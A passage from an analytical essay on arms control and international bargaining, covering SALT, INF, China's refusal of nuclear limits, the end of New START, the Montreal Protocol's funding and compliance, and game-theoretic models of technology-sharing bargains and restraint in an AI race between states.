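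Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side used its own satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles in a warehouse or the warheads on a missile. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded after the 1964 freeze proposal had failed. This is convincing as an explanation of why the agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, but less so as an explanation of the timing. US satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, though the pictures improved a great deal. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large Soviet disadvantage, and the disappearance of that disadvantage by 1972 is probably the main reason Moscow changed its mind.

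The 1972 talks needed rough parity overall, but not in every category. Each side was ahead in something the other wanted to stop.

### The Senate's demand for equal ceilings

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but senators found the unequal launcher numbers harder to accept. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, argued that the US advantages were temporary while the Soviet ones were written into the agreement. About 300 Soviet silos held very large missiles, a type the United States did not have. Once Soviet engineers learned to put ten warheads on each missile, those missiles alone could carry 3,000. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

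Coe and Vaynman think that disputes of this kind arise mainly from inspections, because each side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Their explanation fits Jackson's amendment poorly, because satellites could count the launchers and he would have objected to the numbers even with perfect verification. Like Japan's navy in the 1930s, he cared about formal rank as well as actual strength, and he had a reasonable argument that rank would eventually affect strength.

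Later negotiators followed the Senate's instruction. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and SALT II, signed in 1979, adopted that limit. But President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it was never ratified.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, is a stronger case for Coe and Vaynman. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. In the second round of talks, from 1985, negotiators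 settled on much narrower access. Inspectors could watch one factory on each side, and a sensor at the Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had been using secrecy largely to hide incompetence.

Inspections were clearly decisive in the last stages, after negotiators had settled the other terms. But the balance of missiles had also changed since 1981, when the United States asked the Soviet Union to scrap hundreds of missiles and offered in return to give up missiles it had not yet deployed. By 1987 the United States had several hundred in Europe to trade. The Soviet Union still destroyed more missiles than the United States, 1,846 to 846.

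### China's refusal

In 2019 the Trump administration began pressing for an agreement that would limit China as well as the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 290 warheads that year, against 6,185 for the United States and 6,500 for Russia, counting retired ones. China declined, arguing that its forces were too far behind in numbers and quality for mutual caps to apply to it, as the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recounts. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would happily join if the United States came down to its level, but added that he knew this would not happen.

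China's official position is that the two largest nuclear powers must first make deep cuts, after which others could join them in accepting limits. China has also asked for promises about use instead of limits on numbers, and in 2024 it proposed a treaty in which all five recognised nuclear powers would agree not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States has never made such a promise, partly because its allies rely on the threat that it might use nuclear weapons first.

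China has good reason to be suspicious of arms control between the leading powers. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A freeze at 2019 levels would have left China with one warhead for every 21 American ones. China has since been catching up, and by 2025 it had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had a little over 5,000 each. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. As the earlier payoff model predicts, a laggard that expects to narrow the gap this quickly gains by waiting.

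Secrecy matters too, especially to a state with a small arsenal. If an attack destroyed nine in every ten missiles whose location the attacker knew, a state with 1,000 missiles would keep 100 even if the attacker had located them all. A state with 100 missiles, half of them hidden, would keep 55, but only ten if inspections revealed where the rest were. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, so the difference between 55 and ten could decide whether China was able to retaliate at all.

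But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because some limits would need no inspectors. In 2021 US researchers used commercial satellite images to find around 300 new missile silos in the deserts of northern and western China. Governments could check a limit on silos by satellite, much as they checked SALT I. If inspections were the main obstacle, China should have been willing to discuss such a limit, but it has shown no interest. The gap in numbers therefore explains its refusal better, although fear of inspection would probably become a serious obstacle if China ever agreed to limit warheads or mobile missiles.

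### The end of New START

The last US–Russian limits expired on 5 February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for one more year after expiry. The Quincy Institute urged Washington to accept, with provisions for verification, but no successor followed. Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, attributes the lack of a successor partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to US worries that its arsenal was no longer large enough, given China's build-up. China's refusal to accept limits therefore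 contributed to the end of limits on the United States and Russia.

Washington's position in 2026 is ambitious but vague. In April a US official told the NPT review conference that the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that any written proposal existed. After visiting Beijing in May, President Trump said he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping and received a very positive response. He also denied that he simply wanted to extend New START and add China. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, but spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers politics and trade as well as weapons.

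Even if China reached parity, a three-way treaty would be harder to negotiate than SALT was. If each country had 1,550 deployed warheads, each would face 3,100 belonging to the other two. A US government that wanted to match both rivals combined would need twice the limit of either, and neither rival is likely to agree to that. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

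The Quincy Institute is more hopeful and suggests equal caps on particular kinds of warhead and delivery system. Silos would be a sensible place to start, because China's roughly 300 new ones are not far short of the 450 the United States maintains for its intercontinental missiles. A cap on silos would not require China to accept the large inequality in total warheads, and satellites could verify it.

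The United States may also have something to offer outside the nuclear field. China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding back a $12 billion to $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Withholding it might bring China back to the talks, but Taiwan would bear much of the harm, and the gap in warheads would not narrow.

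## The Montreal Protocol: limits for all, with delay and payment for poorer states

China will not limit its nuclear forces while it is behind, but in 1991 it joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that would end its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These cheap chemicals went into refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans, and they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol is a case of mutual restraint because every member has to make cuts. The rich states that used most of the CFCs cut first and later paid the others to follow.

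### The 1987 terms

Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The original *Article 5*, published by the treaty's UN Ozone Secretariat, gave developing countries ten more years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. These countries could increase their use during the delay, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

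This was a high ceiling for populous countries. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, and India, with about 800 million, could have used 240,000. Together that is more than half of the roughly 1 million tonnes of CFCs the world used in 1986. Per person, though, the limit was far below what rich countries were used to. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one delegate's complaint that developing countries had to stay 70% below the level of developed ones, and that the quota was forcing his country to turn investors away.

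The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled substances from them within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and from 1993 any exports of those substances to non-members would count against the exporting member's own limit. An amendment later banned such exports outright. A state could keep exporting to members without joining if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989).

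DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains why the trade ban worked on some countries and not on others. A country that imported its CFCs could secure its supply by joining. China and India made their own, so the ban had little effect on them, and they could also have supplied other non-members. Suppose that access to CFCs is worth 5 to an importing country and that accepting the treaty's limits reduces that benefit by 3. If every producer is a member, the importer gets 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. If an outside producer will sell to it at a price that reduces the benefit by only 1, it gets 4 by staying out. Bringing in a producer therefore both cut that producer's own use and gave importers more reason to join. The nuclear suppliers had the same problem with China and Pakistan.

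### What China and India wanted

In 1990 the treaty's members accounted for more than 90% of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals, so China and India mattered mainly for what they might do later. DeSombre cites a forecast that the two countries would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. They could use this future growth as leverage, as could a laggard with a high chance of catching up.

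The 1987 treaty offered poorer states little for giving up that growth. Its members promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and financial aid but set no sum, so the promise was about as vague as the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology. India wanted a binding duty to transfer the new technology because a few Western companies controlled it. The Hindu recounts that industrialised countries saw this demand as what the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, called "environmental blackmail", and that it failed after China softened its position. Another delegate fairly objected that rich countries could write laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology.

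India had wanted the protocol's members to make companies hand over licences. In London in June 1990, the members offered money instead. They created the Multilateral Fund, which would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/8*), meaning the extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. These costs could include patents and royalties, so donors would pay for the licences. In August, the Indian government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1990), that joining would cost the government nothing, although it might cost manufacturers and users.

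The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". It named no countries, but Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had reminded the London meeting that two of the non-members contained over a third of mankind. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million at once and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

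On the last day, India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate also promised to recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) puts the fund's initial capital at the full $240 million, though the Multilateral Fund lists a first budget of $160 million.

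The money probably decided whether China would join. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that access to the fund was a major reason it ratified. But at the London meeting the industrial countries also agreed to give up CFCs entirely, so China and India were agreeing to follow states that had accepted a much stricter limit.

| Cut in CFC use | Industrial countries, 1987 terms | Industrial countries, London terms | Developing countries, final terms |
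|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | Already in force | 1999 |
| 50% | By 1999 | 1995 | 2005 |
| 85% | None | 1997 | 2007 |
| 100% | None | 2000, later moved up to 1996 | 2010 |

The ten-year delay became 14 years at the final step because the leading countries sped up their own cuts. They could do so quickly because an unusual rule lets two-thirds of the members tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member six months after notice, including those that voted against it. Since London, such a vote has also needed separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

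### Who controls the money

A committee of 14 states runs the fund, with seven seats for recipients and seven for donors. It tries to decide by consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so four members of either group can block a proposal even if the other ten support it. The first committee included the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan alongside Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. The Ozone Secretariat lists India as a recipient member for 2026.

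Recipients also gained some protection against donors that did not pay. Under the revised Article 5, a developing country can notify the other members that it cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived. The members must then consider what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This protection mattered because some donors missed the first deadline, in January 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that their money had still not arrived in April, and a member of the US delegation to London called the delays "serious".

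By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and recipients had completed 87% of the projects. The approvals average about $125 million a year over 35 years. No donor now pays more than 22% of the total, so at that rate the largest donor would pay less than $28 million a year.

Members agreed in Kigali in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. That is well below the $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion that the treaty's technical panel had estimated. Only $360 million is new money, less than in any earlier replenishment even before adjusting for inflation. A major reason is that the fund still had unspent money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called this underspending a missed opportunity in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Recipients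 also have less to bargain with now that they have given up most of the chemicals.

### Growing first and cutting later

The deal rewarded developing countries for using more CFCs before their limits took effect. Each country's use was frozen at its average from 1995 to 1997, subject to the cap of 0.3 kilograms per person. If a country averaged 150 tonnes in those years when it could have held its use at 100, it could still use 75 tonnes instead of 50 after the 50% cut in 2005, and the fund would have to pay to convert more factories.

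DeSombre reports that in 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The committee then required countries to show that their total use would fall before it would pay to close or convert a plant. It also refused to pay for either at plants built after August 1995. By 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons. DeSombre worried that the large producers might refuse to stop or might keep demanding more money. Malaysia did say that year that it would have to delay its phase-out without more funding.

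That fear proved largely wrong. According to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance*, paying for cuts across a whole industry rather than factory by factory closed the main loopholes in China. Members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs last for decades, so their concentrations in the atmosphere fall much more slowly, but the concentration of CFC-11, once one of the most common, has fallen by about a fifth since the early 1990s.

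The members have since used the same method on other chemicals. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016 they are cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses but are powerful greenhouse gases. China had to freeze its HFC use in 2024, while India has until 2028. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that almost all members have met their first targets and that world consumption peaked in 2023.

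### CFC-11 from eastern China

The largest known violation came after the legal phase-out. In 2018 US government scientists reported that annual worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Journalists and campaigners found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

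A year later, an international team traced the gas using measurements from the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Emissions from eastern China, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. China inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for the gas. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level.

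The recovery is good evidence that outside monitoring can make a large state enforce a limit on its own firms, even without inspectors. It also depended on luck, because the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Scientists never located the source of much of the remaining increase, partly because there are few stations elsewhere. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on regional monitoring, but members meeting in Kigali could not agree on arrangements for host countries. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, still exceed what countries report, and members responded only by encouraging governments to share data and asking for more research.

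### What made the ozone deal easier

DeSombre shows that governments signed the treaty before substitutes for CFCs were ready, although people often say it succeeded because substitutes already existed. DuPont, the leading producer of CFCs, had stopped most of its research on substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, once international limits looked likely. When governments signed the treaty, one producer told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Many eventually sold for five to ten times as much. The treaty created a market for them by ensuring that customers would have to switch, and US taxes raised the price of CFCs.

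Still, a substitute was possible in principle, because customers wanted cold food and stiff foam and did not care which chemical provided them. A government that wants the strongest weapon is harder to satisfy with a substitute. The leading producers also had reason to support the limits. US companies expected strict rules at home, so a treaty stopped foreign competitors from gaining an advantage, and the companies that found substitutes could sell them worldwide. Some of the fund's money came back to them as payment for equipment and expertise.

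Cheating was also much less dangerous than in arms control. Smugglers in the 1990s and foam makers in the 2010s broke the rules for profit, and their sales gave no government power over another. The increase in world CFC-11 emissions after 2012 was about 4% of the late-1980s peak of around 350,000 tonnes a year. Members took six years to notice the increase and could still repair most of the damage, whereas a state could finish a secret weapons programme in that time, before anyone responded.

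These differences limit what other treaties can borrow. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, doubts that the protocol is a model even for other environmental problems. A ten-year grace period is tolerable when each extra year does a little more harm, but it would give a state enough time to build a bomb. A treaty on dangerous capabilities could safely delay only lesser duties, or allow growth up to a ceiling well below the dangerous level. Paying incremental costs also requires a price comparison, which can be made between two refrigerants but not for the security or rank a state loses when it gives up a weapon.

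Other parts of the deal would work without a substitute or companies that support the treaty. Whatever the treaty limits, donors can make part of their money conditional on named states joining. Splitting the votes equally between the two sides and suspending penalties when promised aid doesn't arrive can reassure the weaker side about almost any inducement. Trade bans on non-members need only a product that outsiders cannot easily make or buy elsewhere. This was true for most countries in 1987, but not for the two whose membership mattered most.

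## A formal model of a leader that shares technology to prevent a race

China and India could bargain over the ozone treaty partly because they would still know how to make CFCs if the money stopped. A country that gives up AI research while its rival continues may no longer be able to make such a threat after a few years, and its rival would then have no reason to keep paying. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes that the leader share technology instead of paying money, which keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race if the leader stops sharing.

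### The moves and the payoffs

Two states play over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the gap *G* is the number of units by which the leader is ahead. In each period, events happen in this order:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, adding one unit to its stock. Its research may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse, which harms both states equally.
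3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew before has a chance θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. That ends the race. The winner gets a prize τ in every later period, and the loser pays a cost κ.
4. If nobody has found transformative AI, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to give the other.

Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. The paper's main example uses these values:

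| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| α | Benefit per period from one unit of ordinary knowledge | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's prize per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |
| λφ | Average harm to each state per period from one state's failures | 0.25 |
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |

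The two states split the benefit of any unit they both hold, and the leader gets the whole benefit of a unit that only it holds. Suppose the leader has five units and the laggard three. Each gets 0.45 from each of the three common units, and the leader gets 0.9 from each of its other two, so the leader earns 3.15 per period and the laggard 1.35. If the leader then shares a unit, it earns 2.70 and the laggard 1.80. Sharing moves 0.45 from the leader to the laggard in that period and every later one. At a discount factor of 0.95, that stream is worth 8.55 today.

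The laggard could also find the same unit through its own research, and the leader would then lose the same 0.45 per period. But the laggard would have to pay for the research, and both states would risk another failure. A shared unit carries no such risk in the model, because the leader has already tested it.

### The deal

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard stops all research. Each time the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of technology, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing and never return to the deal. Only the fear of that race enforces the deal, which makes it self-enforcing.

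The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting. But the laggard gives up its chance of winning. When the leader makes the breakthrough, it stops sharing, and the laggard loses κ from then on. Accepting makes sense for the laggard only if the technology it receives before the breakthrough is worth more than that chance.

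### When a wide gap prevents a race

Stafford and Trager describe a Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a laggard far enough behind gives up, or at least accepts a modest offer. They find that it holds only if ordinary AI advances aren't worth too much.

For a laggard with almost no chance of winning, a period of research costs 1, plus 0.25 on average in failures, and gives it a 40% chance of a unit worth α/2 in every later period. With the example's discount factor, that stream is worth 19 times α/2. The research is therefore worthwhile if 0.4 × 19 × α/2 exceeds 1.25, which is true once α is above about 0.33. Below that level, such a laggard drops out without any offer from the leader.

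Above that level the laggard keeps going for the ordinary benefits, and the leader has to decide whether stopping it is worth what the leader would give up. A leader with an unassailable lead no longer fears losing, so only the laggard's failures give it a reason to share. If the leader breaks the deal, the laggard will on average be one unit further behind for the rest of the race. The leader then gains α/2 per period but loses 0.25 per period to extra failures, so it will keep sharing only if α is at most 0.5.

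The example's α of 0.9 is above both thresholds. The laggard will not drop out and the leader will not share, however wide the gap, so they race. AI may well be like this, since a country that will never build the best model can still earn a lot from a good one.

A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that people who fall behind give up. Participants' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on earlier events in the game. This is weak evidence about governments, because the pattern comes from exploratory analyses and neither of the study's two pre-registered hypotheses was supported.

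### When only a middle gap works

In the example, when α is 0.9, both states cooperate only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard defects, and at 3 or more the leader defects. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The table shows how much each state gains by keeping the deal instead of starting a race, calculated from the paper's rules and values and measured in units of one period's research cost.

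| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain, κ = 4 | Leader's gain, κ = 4 | Laggard's gain, κ = 1 | Leader's gain, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | 7.8 | −1.8 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a better than one-in-three chance of winning and won't give that up for a stream of older discoveries. At a gap of 3, its chance is half as large and it would gladly sign, but the leader is safe enough that it would rather keep its discoveries.

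If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard is willing to make a deal at every gap, but the leader never is. The difference between winning and losing has fallen from 5 per period to 2, so the leader no longer minds the risk of a race. In this model, the leader agrees to a deal only if it is afraid of losing, so high stakes can help bring about a deal.

The Goldilocks result also requires that discoveries come quickly enough and that each one is unlikely to bring transformative AI. Stafford and Trager derived these conditions partly from numerical computation. For some other parameter values, the deal works at several gaps. Still, the leader's gain at a gap of 2 is less than the cost of one period's research, so a small change in the assumptions could eliminate that gain. The result shows that such a bargain is possible, but not how likely one is between real states.

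Research on nuclear deals has reached an almost opposite conclusion. Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), find that a deal to stop a weapons programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. Sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. The late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects it will refuse the early offer and continue its programme.

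The two results are less contradictory than they look. Bas and Coe measure how far one state is from a bomb, while *G* measures how far it is behind a rival that is also advancing. Bas and Coe also let the other side fight. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader facing a close laggard can only share or race, so it cannot stop a laggard that would rather race.

### Why payments can unravel

Money looks like a safer inducement than technology, because it does not help the laggard build anything, but the leader may not keep paying. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) describes this problem for nuclear weapons. If a state expects to lose the ability to build them, its rival would like to promise future concessions but will break the promise once the state can no longer build. The state foresees this, so it builds while it can.

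A single large payment does not solve the problem, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager therefore consider regular payments, but the gap then grows because the leader keeps researching and the laggard does not.

Suppose the laggard would drop out of an ordinary race once it was six units behind. When the gap reaches 6, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. At a gap of 5, the laggard knows that its income will end with the leader's next discovery. If ν is 0.4, that discovery is on average only two and a half periods away, so the laggard may do better to start racing now. The leader foresees this and stops paying at a gap of 4, which gives the laggard a reason to race at 3. The same reasoning applies at smaller gaps, so they never make the deal.

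If discovery were slower, with ν at 0.02, the next discovery would be 50 periods away on average, and the laggard might well prefer to keep collecting the money. So payments tend to fail when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Technology sharing can survive in those conditions because each transfer restores the gap, which keeps the laggard's threat as strong as before.

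In other cases, only payments work. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that such deals can last when the payer cannot credibly threaten preventive war and the other state could build a weapon cheaply enough to make it worthwhile. The payer offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, and the other state accepts them at once. If the concessions stop, it starts building. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* names Libya, South Korea and Australia as successful examples.

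Both models depend on whether the recipient keeps its alternative. A state that pauses its nuclear programme remains roughly as far from a weapon as it was, because a bomb design from 1945 still works, but a state that pauses AI development falls further behind as the technology advances. The prospect of preventive war can also remove the alternative. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, finds that if a rival cannot credibly threaten preventive war today but will be able to later, a state must build during the "window of opportunity" or lose its claim to concessions.

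This makes it hard to compensate laggards credibly without making them stronger. Stafford and Trager mention letting a laggard use the leader's AI remotely, without learning how it works. That would be valuable to the laggard and fairly safe for the leader, but as with cash, the leader can cut it off once the laggard has fallen too far behind to respond. Technology sharing is credible because it keeps the laggard dangerous. Studies of nuclear aid found the same feature troubling, since help with civilian technology could also bring a state closer to a bomb.

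### What each side can hide

In the basic model, both states can see everything. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two further versions, where one side cannot check on the other.

In the hidden-research version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. By doing so it may win the race, and it will not fall further behind if it loses. But it cannot use its secret discoveries openly without revealing that it cheated, and any failure it causes also exposes it. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, does not share in the first place. For others, such as when transformative AI is many periods away or when failures are frequent or harmful, the deal holds without monitoring because the laggard does better by saving its money and waiting for the next transfer.

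In the hidden-discoveries version, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader instead hands over one unit every *K* periods, and the gap drifts. If ν is 0.4 and *K* is 2, the leader makes 0.8 discoveries per transfer on average and will eventually run out of things to share. If *K* is 5, it averages two discoveries per transfer and the gap tends to widen. The laggard also cannot tell an unlucky leader from a cheating one, so even honest partners may end up in a race. In the computations, some deals still work when discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable and transformative AI is improbable at each step.

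These results count against the view that no AI deal can work without near-perfect inspection. But neither version covers the case where both states are unable to see what the other is doing, which is closer to the position of two governments with secret laboratories. A real laggard might also hide its research better than the one in the model, by testing on a small scale. Stafford and Trager reply that even if secret research caused no failures, some laggards would still be better off saving the cost, since they would get the leader's discoveries anyway.

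### Where the assumptions are weakest

The deal depends on the laggard being able to restart research at full speed after years without any, which is doubtful because its researchers would emigrate or change fields. In the paper's main example, if the pause lowered the laggard's chance of discovery even slightly, from 0.4 to 0.35, the leader would gain by breaking the deal, whatever the gap between them. A slower rival would be less likely to win and would take less of the leader's market. A workable deal might therefore have to let the laggard continue some research. Stafford and Trager allow for research in related areas, much as the NPT allows research on civilian nuclear power.

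Technology also does not come in units that one government can hand to another. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge consists of evidence together with a framework for interpreting it, and is not a commodity to be "shared". Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, but complex safety technology was hard to pass on without trust and practical experience. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research up to a certain date, or releasing particular milestones on a schedule. Checking either would be easier than counting discoveries, but it would not show that the recipient could use what it got.

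The leader may also be unable to keep its discoveries to itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also models a leader and a follower, and in its model, methods developed at the frontier reach the follower without anyone deciding to share them. The more this happens, the less the leader has to offer or withhold. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that companies already give away much of what would be traded in such a bargain.

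*Agreements Have a Clock* also distinguishes two measures of a lead: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. The second is closer to what a leader needs to know before offering a deal, and it could be much shorter than the first if the follower is speeding up.

The inducement ends when the leader wins, which is when the laggard is most exposed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing enough of the final prize, for example through clauses that distribute a windfall, removes the winner-takes-all incentive. In Stafford and Trager's model, nothing could enforce such a promise, because the game ends once transformative AI exists.

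At a gap of 1, even an enforceable payment would not secure the deal, because the laggard needs another 4.1 to cooperate and the leader can spare only 3.1. A promise that helps the laggard more than it hurts the leader might be enough, such as a binding commitment not to use the new technology against the laggard.

This also makes the NPT an imperfect illustration. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in its negotiation, since some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they would refuse to stop in exchange for civilian technology. But the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made their promise, and in the model a leader that has already won shares nothing. The nuclear powers still wanted a bargain because other states might acquire the weapon later. The model leaves out that danger because its race ends when one state wins.

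The model also leaves out war and sabotage, which a government that feared losing a race might try, and third countries, which would share the harm from failures without having any say in the deal. Failures happen at a fixed rate in the model, so a state cannot speed up by taking more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states choose when to use a risky technology. They find that if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Close and bitter rivals thus most need a deal, but when the gap between them is very small, the technology-sharing bargain may not be available.

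### No option of limiting the leader

The model's most important omission is that the leader cannot limit itself as part of a deal. The leader either shares technology while continuing its own development or races, so the model compares a nonproliferation bargain with a race and leaves out mutual restraint. The model also assumes that whoever reaches transformative AI controls it and benefits from it. If the leader might lose control of what it builds, a deal that leaves only one state developing the technology reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity in the case of the most dangerous technologies. Trager later worked with Emery-Xu and colleagues, who thought it was too soon to say whether nonproliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly would be the most feasible for AI.

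Two models published in 2026 include the leader's missing choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each of two states can race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. In the paper's case of well-informed enemies, if the two are level, each will match the other's pause once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If one has a 73% chance of winning, that ratio falls to about 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the laggard.

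So a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, the reverse of the pattern in Stafford and Trager's example. This is partly because of how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, someone still wins when both states pause, usually the leader, so a pause is more like a slower, safer race than a halt. It would be much harder to persuade the leader to pause if that meant giving up its chance of winning.

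In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the players are firms that can slow down or stop at any time, though the paper suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and danger arises whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, restraint is stable and racing forever is not. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The same trust dilemma also arises in proposals for every state to stop.

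In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead and slows to the pace of safety research, while its rival continues at full speed until it catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both do better than in a race. If the rival never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. Unlike Stafford and Trager's leader, which gives away old discoveries and keeps its lead, this leader gives away no discoveries and lets its rival catch up.

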